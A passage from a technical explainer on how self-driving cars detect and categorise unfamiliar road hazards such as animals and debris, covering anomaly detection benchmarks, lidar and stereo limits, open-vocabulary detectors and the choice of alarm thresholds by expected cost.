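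The comparison covers methods published in 2023 or earlier. On a set of 10 images, a single image can noticeably change a result. Some of the objects may also be known unknowns. Schmarje and colleagues note that Cityscapes has a "dynamic" label for movable things such as bags, bins and animals. This label is not one of the 19 standard classes, so a network trained on Cityscapes may have had dogs in its training images without learning to classify them.

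Speed is another limitation. In Schmarje and colleagues' comparison, PEBAL and RPL processed about three images a second, while their own box detector, UNCOVER, processed 26. A car at 90 km/h travels about 8 metres between images at three a second and about 1 metre at 26. However, UNCOVER found only 50% of the small objects in Lost and Found, while RPL found 70%.

### Learning what a normal road looks like

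Visual anomaly detection needs no list of classes. Factories train it only on images of undamaged products, then use it to find scratches and dents. In AD4AD, published in April 2026, Genilotti and colleagues tested eight such methods on 1,850 frames from 10 scenes in AnoVox, a simulated driving dataset. About 15% of the frames contained an unexpected object, and the methods were trained only on frames without one.

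PatchCore stores the features of many small patches of normal images, then compares each patch of a new image with its closest stored match. Dinomaly uses a pretrained network to turn the image into features and trains a second network to reconstruct those features. Like MEPU, it treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of something unusual.

| Method and base network | Normal and anomalous images separated | Average precision for pixels | Memory | Time per image |
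|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore, DeiT-Small | 0.99 | 0.02 | 105 MB | 35 ms |
| PaDiM, WideResNet | 0.98 | 0.28 | 3,900 MB | 24 s |
| CFA, WideResNet | 0.96 | 0.68 | 148 MB | 195 ms |
| Dinomaly, DeiT-Small | 1.00 | 0.66 | 149 MB | 45 ms |
| Tiny-Dinomaly, DeiT-Tiny | 0.99 | 0.66 | 38 MB | 19 ms |

The second column gives the chance that an anomalous image scores higher than a normal one. All five methods do well on this measure, but PatchCore rarely marks the right pixels. A car using it could detect that something was wrong but would rarely be able to locate it. Genilotti and colleagues attribute this to PatchCore's lack of information about position. For example, a branch in the lane may closely match a stored patch of a roadside tree.

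Tiny-Dinomaly is small and fast enough to run in a car, processing about 50 images a second on an ordinary Intel processor. But even Dinomaly tended to miss objects that covered few pixels, and it sometimes marked the wrong area on curves. The simulated roads also vary far less than real ones. On a real road, a new shopfront or an unusual shadow could differ from the training images as much as a kangaroo does, so the false alarm rate would probably be higher.

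### Measuring filled space

Lidar can detect that something is blocking the lane without identifying it. Stereo cameras can do the same by comparing an object's position in images from two side-by-side cameras.

An occupancy map collects these measurements in a grid. Each cell holds the probability that something fills it, and each new measurement changes that probability:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(p / (1 − p))

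Here p is the probability that the cell is filled, based on the latest measurement alone, and the log-odds of a probability q are ln(q / (1 − q)). A cell starts at 50%, which is a log-odds of 0. If three laser sweeps in a row each suggest a 70% chance that the cell is filled, the total is 3 × 0.847 ≈ 2.54, which corresponds to 93%. A beam that passes through the cell lowers the total. At 20 sweeps a second, a car travelling at 90 km/h covers less than 4 metres during the three sweeps.

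Small and distant objects can fall between lidar beams. The lidar that recorded DriveOSS has 128 beams spread over 45 degrees, or about 0.35 degrees between neighbours if they are evenly spaced. At 10 metres the beams are 6 centimetres apart, so a brick 20 centimetres high would be hit by about three of them. At 57 metres, the distance a car needs to stop from 90 km/h, the gap is 35 centimetres. The brick might be hit by one beam or none, and a deer's body, one metre high, by about three.

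Stereo cameras lose accuracy even faster, because their distance error grows with the square of the distance:

distance error = distance² × matching error / (focal length × spacing between cameras)

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, cameras 0.3 metres apart and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, the error in estimated distance is 8 centimetres at 10 metres and 2.7 metres at 57 metres. At 57 metres, the cameras could not reliably separate a low object from the road behind it.

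Flat objects are difficult to detect at any distance. A metal sheet on the road could damage a tyre, but it has almost the same shape as the road. Schmarje and colleagues' depth check is designed to remove flat things such as painted markings, so it can miss flat hazards too. Soft objects can be difficult for other reasons. Dark fur may reflect too little laser light at long range, and stereo matching can fail on a plain duvet because its parts look alike.

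Detection based on geometry also picks up things that a car could safely drive through, such as plastic bags. Steam from a manhole reflects laser light and can look like a solid block. Radar can help because radio waves mostly pass through steam. Waiting for more laser sweeps would also filter out some drifting steam, but it would delay braking for a real animal.

### Finding unfamiliar objects in lidar points

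Networks can give each lidar point an anomaly score, much as anomaly segmentation does for pixels. Yan and colleagues built DriveOSS, published in October 2026, to test this on real roads. It has 12,661 frames from 52 scenes, recorded with a lidar and six cameras in clear weather, cloud, rain, snow and darkness. The training scenes contain only known objects, while the test scenes add unknown ones such as chairs, ladders, cardboard boxes and shopping carts. The team recorded the test scenes on different routes so that a network could not rely on familiar backgrounds. The published list of unknown objects includes no animals.

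The best overall method was LIDO, which compares each point's features with those of the known classes. It had to flag 33% of the ordinary points to catch 95% of the unknown ones. Another combination had a higher average precision, 12.6% against LIDO's 4.4%, but had to flag every ordinary point to catch the same share of unknown ones.

The team then fixed each method's threshold on separate validation scenes and applied it to the test. The points LIDO flagged as unknown had an IoU of only 1.07% with the true unknown points. If the threshold still caught about 95% of the unknown points, roughly one flagged point in 90 was correct. LIDO's average IoU on the known classes also fell, from 41% to 23%, because it relabelled so many ordinary points as unknown.

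The lidar did register the objects in these results, since every labelled unknown point is a place where the laser hit something, but the networks failed to separate these points from the rest. DriveOSS did not test a simple check for anything standing above the road surface. Such a check might find a chair without determining whether chairs are familiar.

Adding cameras to one network raised its average IoU on known classes in ordinary scenes from 35% to 48%, but made all five of its anomaly scores worse at separating known from unknown points. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, November 2026) had more success by limiting what the cameras could change. It divides the ground into cells 25 centimetres wide and looks up relevant parts of eight camera images for each cell that contains lidar points. This visual information can shift a point's lidar feature vector by at most 10% of its length. The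 original LIDO scoring rule then produces the anomaly score.

On Spotting the Unexpected, a lidar benchmark recorded in clear daylight, ReinSeg raised LIDO's average precision from 27.5% to 35.7% and cut the share of ordinary points wrongly flagged at 95% recall from 34.9% to 10.6%. ReinSeg also did better than lidar alone when camera images were missing or corrupted. But a rate of 10.6% still means about 10,500 false points per scan, compared with an average of 45 real ones. The test also stopped at 50 metres, less than the stopping distance at 90 km/h.

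### The limit on learning from known objects

Better networks will probably improve these figures, but there are mathematical limits to what they can guarantee. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a standard definition: a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, will almost certainly come close to the best possible result. They found a condition that unfamiliar-object detection must satisfy to be learnable, and proved that in several settings no algorithm can learn it.

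The earlier example of car lengths shows how this can happen. Suppose 5% of cars are between 4.8 and 5 metres long and none are longer. The system trains only on cars, and its test contains equal numbers of cars and unfamiliar objects. The table compares two rules in two possible worlds.

| | Error if all unfamiliar objects are 9 metres long | Error if half are 9 metres long and half are 4.8 to 5 metres |
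|---|---|---|
| Flag everything over 5 metres | 0% | 25% |
| Flag everything over 4.8 metres | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The better rule depends on which world the system is in. The training data contain only cars and are identical in both worlds, so no number of additional cars would show which rule is better. The developer therefore has to assume something about the unfamiliar objects.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a more hopeful result by relaxing the standard for success. The stricter standard, uniform learnability, requires one amount of training data to be enough in every case. Several problems that are impossible under this standard become learnable if the amount may vary from case to case. However, a driving company cannot work out from this result how much data its own case needs.

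The theorem implies that a detector trained only on known objects cannot be guaranteed to recognise every unfamiliar object on the road, though it may still recognise some, such as kangaroos. Fang and colleagues note that some conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice. Roads also restrict what a hazard can be, since it usually lies on or near the driving surface and often stands above it or looks different from asphalt.

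Each of these assumptions has exceptions. A kangaroo in daylight satisfies all of them, but a metal sheet lies flat, and a grey kitten at night hardly differs from the road. Geometric methods avoid part of the problem because they test whether a space is filled, regardless of what the training images contained. They still have to assume how high an object must be to matter. A company can record that height, then search crash reports and road-debris records for hazards that were lower.

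## Giving an unfamiliar object a rough category

A planner that receives only the label "unknown" has no basis for predicting whether the object will move. Uber's software in Tempe treated "other" objects as stationary. That works for a mattress, which the car can steer round, but a deer on the verge may move into the road. At 25 metres per second, a car reaches a point 57 metres ahead in 2.3 seconds. A deer trotting at 4 metres per second covers 9 metres in that time, which is enough to take it from the verge into the car's lane.

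A rough category would help a car choose how to respond to an unfamiliar object. *TARO* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2025) contrasts an "unknown animal", for which a car should stop urgently, with "unknown debris", for which it should change lanes safely. Researchers have tried to produce such categories by placing objects in a tree of classes or by using models trained on images together with text.

### Stopping part-way down a class tree

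A class tree starts from a root that stands for any object. Broad categories such as "animal" and "vehicle" branch off it, and named classes such as "dog" sit at the ends of the branches. A detector using the tree follows a branch to its end for a known object and stops earlier for an unfamiliar one.

*Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition* (2018) describes a way to give unfamiliar objects a rough category when classifying whole images. The classifier starts at the root of a category tree and chooses the most likely branch at each level. It stops when its probabilities for the next branches are nearly equal. If it reaches "animal" and then gives dog, horse and giraffe about a third each, it answers "animal". If it gives horse 95%, it continues to "horse". It could easily give a zebra 95% for horse, for the same reason that softmax labelled a deer "car". *Unknown-Aware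 Hierarchical Object Detection in the Context of Automated Driving* (2023) applied this approach to object detectors for driving.

A system can also start with specific classes and move up to broader categories, as *Confident AI* (2022) explains. Suppose the scores for an animal are 0.45 for horse, 0.30 for dog, 0.15 for cow and 0.10 for car, and the system needs 0.80 to give an answer. No single class reaches that, but the scores for the three animals add up to 0.90, so the answer is "animal". This addition is reliable only if every score is a calibrated probability, which is hard to achieve. *Confident AI* therefore estimates the probability of each category from the scores that labelled examples received.

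F. Schaller's *Open-World Hierarchical Perception* (2026) applies the upward method to road objects. According to the code's page on AlphaNeural, the software can move from "truck" to "transport vehicle" to "vehicle" when an overloaded truck fits no narrower class. Each branch has a minimum level of detail, so the software never returns "object", which would be useless to a planner. If the evidence does not support even the broadest permitted category, it returns "unknown obstacle". The method needs no further training because it combines an existing detector with CLIP.

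### BOUND: training the broad categories along with the classes

BOUND, first called TARO, learns the tree while it learns to detect objects. The tree comes from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, with some correction by hand, since a word can have several meanings. For example, a "toaster" in WordNet can be a kitchen appliance or a person proposing a toast.

The detector gives every class and every broad category a score between 0 and 1, and then adjusts each class's score using its parent's:

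adjusted score = class score × (parent score)^α

If "dog" scores 0.8 and "animal" scores 0.5, the adjusted score for "dog" is 0.40 when α is 1 and 0.70 when α is 0.2. BOUND learns a separate α for each class. *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* uses two birds to explain why. A sparrow looks like a typical bird, so its score should depend heavily on the "bird" score, while a penguin's should depend on it less.

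The tree also changes how BOUND treats unlabelled objects in training. If a region matches no labelled box, the training procedure lowers its scores for all the named classes but doesn't change its scores for broad categories. An unlabelled zebra can therefore keep a high "animal" score. BOUND then compares this score with the lowest broad-category score of any labelled object in the same image. If that lowest score is 0.7 and the zebra's region scores 0.75, the region becomes a candidate unknown object.

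A separate objectness score uses a function called sparsemax, which, unlike softmax, can give weak candidates a score of exactly zero. For three regions with raw scores of 1, 0.8 and −1, softmax gives 51%, 42% and 7%, while sparsemax gives 60%, 40% and 0%. Zero scores suit detection because most candidate regions contain only background. Replacing sparsemax with softmax lowered unknown recall by about 3 percentage points in each task.

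In Task 1 of the mixed split, BOUND found 20.9% of the unknown objects and gave 29.9% of those the right parent category, so it both found and correctly categorised only about 6% of all unknown objects. The share of found objects given the right category was 15.3% in Task 2 and 28.6% in Task 3. On the grouped split, this share was only 4% to 5%, because a detector that has learned only animals, people and vehicles has no examples to learn "food" from.

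BOUND's accuracy depends heavily on the depth of the tree. Its developers also tested it on LVIS, a collection with about 1,200 classes, of which they randomly chose two thirds as known. BOUND chose the right category for 79.5% of the unknown objects it found with a three-level tree, but only 38.1% with a five-level tree. The shallower tree would probably suit a car better, since whether an unfamiliar animal is a hoofed mammal or a carnivore makes little difference to planning.

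A tree built from word meanings may not contain the divisions a car needs. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) instead bases its categories on the law and on which objects a car could collide with. Its legal tree has 39 categories on seven levels, and objects share a category if the same legal requirements apply to them. But this approach might not separate a moose from a hedgehog, although hitting a moose can kill the people in the car. Dividing animals by size might be more useful than dividing them by word meaning or law.

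### How NEST makes room for a zebra

Zhang and colleagues added a categoriser to their detector NEST. It works on boxes that the detector has already labelled "unknown", and it can be added to other detectors without retraining them. It first condenses the features of each box into 32 numbers, written z. Each known class is a bell curve in this space, with a mean μ and a variance v that the categoriser learns. A category with n known members has the score

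p(z) = (1/n) × Σ N(z; μ_j, v_j + Δ)

Here N is the height of a bell curve at z, j runs over the members, and Δ is an extra variance that the categoriser learns for each category. The score for "animal" is the average height of its members' bell curves at z, with each curve widened to leave room for animals missing from the training labels.

The root, "object", works the same way, except that a single wide curve represents each category below it. Without enough widening, this curve can score higher than "animal" for any animal that does not closely resemble a known one. Suppose there is one feature instead of 32. Dogs have a mean of 2 and giraffes a mean of 8, both with a variance of 1, and a zebra appears at 11. The root has no widening of its own, and its one other branch is too far away to affect the result.

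| | Score for "animal" | Score for "object" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No widening (Δ = 0) | 0.002 | 0.010 | Object |
| Variance widened by 3 | 0.032 | 0.014 | Animal |

The categoriser has no zebras to train on, so it uses known animals to learn how broad a category to choose. In some rounds, it temporarily removes the giraffe curve from "animal" and learns to output "animal" for a labelled giraffe's features from the dog curve alone. In other rounds, it removes the whole animal branch and learns to output "object". Without these removals, the categoriser output "object" for 99.5% of the Task 1 objects that belonged in a narrower category.

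The usual benchmarks are poor tests of this skill because they tend to introduce all the classes of a category together. Zhang and colleagues therefore divided COCO's 80 classes at random. In Task 1 of their split, dogs and giraffes are the only known animals, so zebras are unknown.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category, among unknown objects found | 65.0% | 36.9% | 49.5% |
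| Found and given the correct category, among all unknown objects | 32.2% | 17.4% | 26.7% |

The Task 1 result looks best partly because "object" was the correct answer for about half of the unknown objects. In Task 3, "object" was never correct, so the 49.5% result there is a better guide to how well the categoriser chooses between categories. The best of four earlier methods reached 45.4% on the same boxes. Widening contributed 12 percentage points to the Task 3 result.

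These results are averages over furniture, food and other everyday things, so they do not show how likely NEST would be to label a zebra "animal". COCO has no class for road debris, so the tests also do not cover the problem that motivated the work, which was telling animals from debris. The categoriser also keeps a category only if at least two of its branches contain known classes, so a company that had labelled dogs but no other animal would get only "object" for a zebra.

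### Why open-vocabulary detection is still limited to a list

Models trained on images paired with text offer another way to categorise an object. CLIP converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers in the same space, so a photograph of a zebra lies close to the word "zebra". An open-vocabulary detector uses such a space to compare each region of an image with the names in a text prompt. An engineer can add a class by typing its name, without collecting or labelling any images.

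An open-vocabulary detector searches only for what its prompt names. This is useful when somebody knows the target in advance, as in "find the bottle", but open-world detection also has to find objects that nobody thought to name. If the prompt lists "car, pedestrian, cyclist", the detector does not search for zebras, even if its training included thousands of them, so it has the same gap as a closed-set detector.

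In *From Open Vocabulary to Open World* (2024), Li, Xiang and colleagues prompted YOLO-World, a fast open-vocabulary detector, with the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC. It gave teddy bears the name of one of those classes and missed plates altogether. They found that objects close in meaning to a prompted class tend to get its name, while more distant ones go undetected. ViLD, an early open-vocabulary detector, could fail even when prompted with suitable names. According to *Open-vocabulary Object Detection via Vision and Language Knowledge Distillation* (2021), it most often missed the object, as it did with a lift car, and less often misnamed it, as when it labelled half a waffle iron "calculator".

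One way to cover unfamiliar objects is to add a general word to the prompt, but the results depend heavily on which word. In Task 1 of the mixed split, YOLO-World found 16.6% of unknown objects with the prompt "object", 5.9% with "anything", 1.6% with "unknown" and 0.9% with "entity". The driving benchmark *WayPOP* (2026) avoids "object" as too broad and uses ten narrower prompts, such as "road debris", "lost cargo" and "road hazard", none of which names an animal.

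Li and colleagues' remedy has two parts. One builds an artificial prompt for things unlike the known classes:

unknown = "object" − 0.4 × average of the known class names

Each term is a list of numbers from the text space, with the average scaled to length 1. The subtraction moves the prompt away from cars and pedestrians, which the detector already finds by name. The other part trains a small network for each known class to check whether a region resembles that class. If the detector gives something like a teddy bear the name of a known class, these networks can reject the name and mark the box "unknown".

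| Task 1 | Unknown recall | Unknown objects given a known name |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World with "object", mixed split | 16.6% | 9,070 |
| With the remedy, mixed split | 73.5% | 1,038 |
| YOLO-World with "object", nuScenes | 2.1% | 12,316 |
| With the remedy, nuScenes | 45.5% | 1,724 |

The gain is large on both datasets, but the remedy only labels these objects "unknown". A developer who wants a rough category could put "animal" and "debris" in the prompt. Li and colleagues' nuScenes test included both words among six obstacle classes, on which unmodified YOLO-World reached an average precision of only 9.3%. Training the class prompts on labelled road images raised this to 25.3%. So a suitable word in the prompt is not enough when the images differ from those used in pretraining.

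### Clipomaly: finding a region first and naming it afterwards

Reichard, Brasch and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation*, avoid fixing the whole prompt in advance. Their method, Clipomaly, starts with the known classes of Cityscapes and adds a name only after it has found something that fits them poorly:

1. Compare each part of the image with the known names, and calculate the entropy of the resulting probabilities, −Σ p ln p. Entropy is high when no name stands out. With three names, it is 0.11 for probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, and 1.10 for three equal ones.
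2. Take the most certain 10% of pixels as examples of known things and the most uncertain 10% as examples of unknown things. An algorithm called graph cut then divides the image between them.
3. Collect possible names from an image-tagging model or a large dictionary, and choose the one that best matches the unknown region.
4. Add this name to the known ones, and assign every pixel to a name again.

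Step 2 picks out the most uncertain pixels in every image, even one of an empty road, so the last step has to put ordinary asphalt back in the class "road".

On RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 images, 30 of which contain animals, Clipomaly with the tagging model had an average precision of 84.7%, compared with 82.4% for UNO, the best earlier method in the comparison. But to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pixels, Clipomaly wrongly flagged 14.9% of ordinary ones, while UNO flagged only 9.2%. On the Anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, UNO did better on both measures, with an average precision of 96.1% against 92.2%. Adding names only slightly lowered the average IoU of the known classes on Cityscapes, from 69.8% to 69.6%.

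Reichard and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less for their method because each wrongly flagged region still receives a meaningful name. That helps if the name is "puddle" and the planner has a rule for puddles, but not if the name is wrong. In one image, the version of Clipomaly that can add several names produced both "fox" and "puddle", which they count as an example of its false positives.

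The tagging model produced names closer to human labels than the two dictionaries did. It scored 0.69 on a measure of similarity in meaning, while the dictionaries scored 0.44 and 0.50. The dictionaries scored lower partly because some of their answers were too specific, such as "Indian elephant" where a person had written "elephant", although the two names are equally useful to a planner.

### VOLA: predicting how to treat a region

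A name such as "zebra" is useful to a planner only if some rule connects it with a way to drive. Developers would need such a rule for every name the software might produce. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *VOLA*, remove this step by predicting two properties of each pixel directly. Drivability has seven ranks, from 0 for places the car must not enter to 6 for its own lane. Vulnerability has five:

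| Rank | What occupies the region |
|---|---|
| 4 | People, cyclists and animals |
| 3 | Cars, trucks and buses |
| 2 | Walls, buildings and other heavy structures |
| 1 | Light obstacles and roadside objects |
| 0 | Nothing to collide with |

VOLA is built on Qwen3.5-4B, a model trained on images and text. Qwen normally answers in words, which takes time because it produces them one at a time. VOLA runs the model once and takes the image features from layer 19 of 32, before the model produces any text. Each set of features describes a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and a smaller network restores the outlines of objects. The training images were 3,752 frames from a driving simulator, where software can label every pixel automatically.

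The main test used real photographs of unfamiliar objects from SegmentMeIfYouCan. On average, VOLA gave the correct vulnerability rank to 69.4% of the pixels in each rank. The best network trained on the same labels without a language model reached 57.1%, and the best image-and-text model that worked only from prompts reached 53.9%. VOLA reached 77.5% for people and animals but only 38.3% for light obstacles. It labelled both nearby and distant cows more consistently than the two trained networks shown for comparison, which largely missed the distant cows.

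Almost every trained network marked the unfamiliar objects as things the car should not drive into. VOLA and the networks without language models all marked at least 97% of the pixels on these objects as non-drivable. The language model therefore mainly helped identify what kind of object was in the way. The score counts only pixels on the unfamiliar objects, so it does not measure how often VOLA would mark empty road as an animal.

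An object's vulnerability also doesn't fully indicate how it will move or how dangerous it is. A sleeping dog, a running deer and a moose all get rank 4, although their movements need different forecasts and they pose different risks to the people in the car. Zhang and colleagues have not yet connected VOLA to a planner, so nobody has shown that its ranks lead to safer driving.

### Does training on the web abolish unknown unknowns?

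Some of these models learned from enormous collections of web images, which cover most common things, probably including zebras, mattresses and mirror balls. One could therefore argue that almost nothing on a road would be an unknown unknown to such a model, but objects with no standard form, such as crash debris, are harder for the training data to cover.

But a model can miss objects on the road even when their class was in its training data. The unknown objects in Li and colleagues' first nuScenes test included pedestrians and traffic cones, which are common in web photographs. When prompted with "object", YOLO-World found only 2.1% of the unknown objects. Li and colleagues conclude that such models fail because they cannot apply the prior knowledge they have. Larger models may apply it better, but a developer would have to test them on road images.

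Distance makes the problem harder. Suppose a zebra 1.3 metres high and 2.3 metres long stands 80 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. It covers about 16 by 29 pixels, which is less than half of one VOLA square. Li and colleagues' detector shrinks each image to fit within 640 by 640 pixels. If the original is 1,600 pixels wide, the zebra is then about 6 pixels high and 12 long. At night, its stripes may not show. Web photographs of zebras are mostly taken to show the animal clearly, so they contain few examples of a dark smudge this size.

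The system also has little time. A car travelling at 25 metres per second needs 57 metres to stop, so if the zebra is 80 metres away, the car must start braking within 23 metres, or 0.9 seconds. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2024) describes YOLO-World as fast enough for real-time use. Reichard and colleagues warn that Clipomaly's tagging model may need too much computing power for a car, and the faster dictionary version is less accurate. VOLA saves time by producing no text, but Zhang and colleagues give no processing times. Waymo finds vision-language models too slow for real-time control.

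Web-scale training therefore reduces the number of object classes that are new to a model, but a self-driving vehicle still needs a detector that reports objects it cannot identify.

### One zebra, several reports

Suppose an escaped zebra is standing on a road in daylight, 30 metres from the car. Nobody has compared the methods in this situation, so the table shows what each would probably report, judging by its design and published results.

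| Method | Likely report | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-set detector that has learned horses | "Horse" | Treats the zebra as background |
| BOUND | "Unknown animal" | Misses the zebra or chooses the wrong branch |
| NEST, with dogs and giraffes as known animals | "Animal" | Falls back to "object" |
| Schaller's method | "Animal", if the tree includes it | Reports only "unknown obstacle" |
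| YOLO-World, prompted with road users | Nothing, or the name of a road user | Nobody put "zebra" or "animal" in the prompt |
| YOLO-World with Li and colleagues' remedy | "Unknown" | Gives no sign that the object may move |
| Clipomaly | "Zebra", with an outline | The tagging model or dictionary supplies a poor name |
| VOLA | Not drivable, vulnerability rank 4 | Gives part of the zebra a lower rank |

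If a closed-set detector labels a zebra a horse, its wrong answer may be more useful than a correct "unknown", because a zebra moves much like a horse. "Zebra" is the most exact answer, but the prediction module probably has no forecast for zebras and would have to treat one as an animal anyway.

At 80 metres in the dark, most of these methods would have too little detail to choose a category. The lidar might register a few points on the zebra's body, which is enough to report an object. As the car approaches, the label could change from "object" to "animal" and perhaps to "horse". The tracker has to keep the zebra's earlier positions each time the label changes. Uber's software in Tempe failed to keep earlier positions when it relabelled an object.

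## Choosing the alarm threshold and judging the remaining risk

A detector for unfamiliar objects gives each object a score, and developers must decide how high the score has to be before the car reacts. A lower threshold catches more animals but also makes the car react to more shadows. Any threshold misses some hazards, so developers also have to estimate the remaining risk and persuade regulators that it is small enough.

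### Why most alarms are false

Unfamiliar hazards are rare, so even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a car meets one real hazard every 10,000 km and its detector flags 95% of them, but also raises one false alarm every 100 km. Over 10,000 km it will average 0.95 real alarms and 100 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 100) = 0.94%

Statisticians call the frequency of real hazards the base rate, and people often forget it when they hear that a detector is "95% accurate". The table uses invented figures to show how the share changes with different detectors.

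| Detector | False alarms per 10,000 km | Share of alarms that are real | Hazards missed per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 0.94% | 5 |
| Flags every hazard | 100 | 0.99% | 0 |
| Raises half as many false alarms | 50 | 1.9% | 5 |
| Has a strict threshold and flags only 70% of hazards | 1 | 41% | 30 |

Finding the last 5% of hazards barely changes the share of alarms that are real, because false alarms still outnumber real ones by 100 to 1. With the strict threshold, each alarm is far more likely to be real, but the car misses six times as many hazards.

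### When braking is worth the cost

A planner that braked only when a hazard was more likely than not would ignore nearly all of the first detector's alarms. It makes more sense to compare costs. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, C_brake the cost of braking for nothing, and C_hit the cost of failing to brake for a real hazard. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_brake, and driving on has an expected cost of p × C_hit. Braking is therefore better when

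p > C_brake / (C_brake + C_hit)

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as needless braking, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. An average alarm from the first detector has a 0.94% chance of being real, which is more than nine times the threshold, so the car should brake even though more than 99% of these alarms are false.

Weighing needless braking against collisions can also show which detector is better. Suppose needless braking counts as 1 unit of harm and a collision as 1,000, and every missed hazard leads to a collision. Over a million kilometres, the first detector causes 10,000 cases of needless braking and 5 collisions, a total of 15,000 units. The strict detector causes 100 cases of needless braking and 30 collisions, a total of 30,100. The first detector therefore does about half as much harm, even though its alarms are less credible. It remains better as long as a collision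 is more than about 400 times as harmful as needless braking.

This ratio is partly a moral judgement. Hitting a moose can kill the people in the car, whereas the main harm in hitting a duck is to the duck. If a company counts the duck's death as only 50 times as bad as needless braking, the threshold rises to about 2%, and the car should ignore an average alarm if a duck is known to be the only thing it could hit. The planner can't identify an unfamiliar object, but a rough category such as "large animal" would help it choose the right threshold.

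### Matching the response to the probability

So far the car has had only two options, but a planner can also slow gently, leave more room or change lanes. Each response carries a different penalty when needless and prevents a different share of the harm from a real hazard. Suppose slowing gently has a penalty of 0.2 and prevents 40% of the harm, while hard braking has a penalty of 10 and prevents 95%. The penalty for a collision is still 1,000.

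| Chance that the hazard is real | Expected cost of driving on | Expected cost of slowing gently | Expected cost of braking hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.94% | 9.4 | 5.8 | 10.4 |
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 18 |

With these figures, the car should drive on when the probability is below 0.05%, slow gently between 0.05% and 1.75%, and brake hard above that. An average alarm falls in the middle range. Most alarms from a sensitive detector would slow the car only slightly, which answers much of the objection that such a detector would make the car undrivable.

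Hard braking costs more mainly because of the traffic behind. If a following driver reacts after a delay and then brakes in the same way, the gap between the vehicles shrinks by

lost gap = drop in speed × driver's delay

If the driver behind starts braking 1.5 seconds after the car does, a full stop from 25 metres per second (90 km/h) uses up 37.5 metres of the gap between them. Slowing to 20 metres per second uses up only 7.5 metres. A driver following 30 metres behind would hit the car in the first case and have plenty of room in the second. The planner should therefore consider the distance to the vehicle behind when deciding whether and how hard to brake, and brake more readily when the road behind is empty.

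The European Commission's 2022 regulation limits acceleration and braking to 2.4 m/s² in vehicles that carry standing or unrestrained passengers, although it allows more in an emergency. At that rate, a shuttle needs about 40 metres to brake from 50 km/h, compared with 14 metres at 7 m/s². To stay within the limit, it has to start slowing for a doubtful object much earlier than a car would.

Remote staff can help only after these quick decisions. Under the EU regulation, a "remote intervention operator" may not drive the vehicle, but can ask it to stop safely or confirm a manoeuvre it proposes while stationary. The regulation's standard safe stop, the "minimal risk manoeuvre", is meant to brake no harder than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 90 km/h takes 78 metres. A car that detects a deer 60 metres away at this speed needs its emergency brakes, and can ask the operator afterwards whether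 it is safe to drive round the animal.

### Waiting for another image

Many false alarms last for only one image, so a planner can reduce them by waiting for confirmation. Suppose a camera takes 10 images a second, and the detector flags a real animal in 80% of images and a harmless patch of road in 1%, independently in each image.

| Rule | Chance of flagging a real animal | Chance of flagging a harmless patch | Distance covered while waiting, at 90 km/h |
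|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 80% | 1% | 0 m |
| At least two of three images | 90% | 0.03% | 2.5 to 5 m |
| Three images in a row | 51% | 0.0001% | 5 m |

Requiring two of three images is better than relying on one in both respects, and the vehicle travels no more than 5 metres further before the alarm. Requiring three in a row would miss the animal in about half of attempts. With a slower detector, the vehicle would travel further for each extra image.

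But errors in successive images are rarely independent. A shadow that looks like an animal in one image will probably look like one in the next. The effect on p is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability of a real hazard divided by the probability of a false alarm. A second flag at the same place multiplies the odds by

chance of a second flag if the hazard is real / chance of a second flag if it is not

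An average alarm has odds of 0.0095 of being correct. If errors in successive images are independent, a second flag multiplies these odds by 0.80/0.01, or 80, and raises the probability from 0.94% to 43%. If half of all false alarms persist into the next image, the second flag multiplies the odds by only 1.6, and the probability rises to 1.5%. By the earlier thresholds, the car should brake hard in the first case and keep slowing gently in the second. Developers therefore need to measure how long false alarms last on real roads.

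The car can start to slow at the first flag, while it waits for confirmation, and brake harder if later images confirm the object. Uber's system in Tempe instead held back its brakes for a second while the car continued at almost full speed. A different sensor can also confirm an object better than another camera image can, since a shadow that looks like an object in a camera image does not reflect laser light.

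### Leaving out objects that do not matter

Developers can also reduce false alarms by limiting which objects can trigger an alarm. Bunel and colleagues define an "object of interest" as something with at least one of three properties: it decides its own movements, it is an obstacle where vehicles can drive, or it gives information about traffic rules. A deer has the first property, and a fallen branch on the road has the second. Everything else, such as a statue in a garden, counts as background.

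Suppose that 80 of the 100 false alarms per 10,000 km come from shop displays, hedges and other things well away from the road. A filter removes these but also discards 10% of the real alarms, perhaps because it misjudges where the road ends. Real alarms fall from 0.95 to 0.86 per 10,000 km, so the vehicle misses nearly ten more hazards per million kilometres. However, the share of alarms that are real rises to 4.1%, which is above the threshold for hard braking in the earlier example.

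The filter has to allow for movement. A deer on the verge can reach the lane before the car has passed, so the planner must monitor a strip that extends well beyond the lane. The strip can be narrower for an object that has stayed still and looks like a mattress.

Bunel and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall when detecting objects for driving, because false detections can disrupt the car's decisions and other sensors can help balance precision and recall. This is reasonable if every detection leads to hard braking, but if the planner can respond mildly, recall matters more, at least where a collision would be serious. The argument also depends on another sensor finding what the camera misses, and developers would have to test whether that happens with dark animals and low debris.

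### Complaints about needless braking

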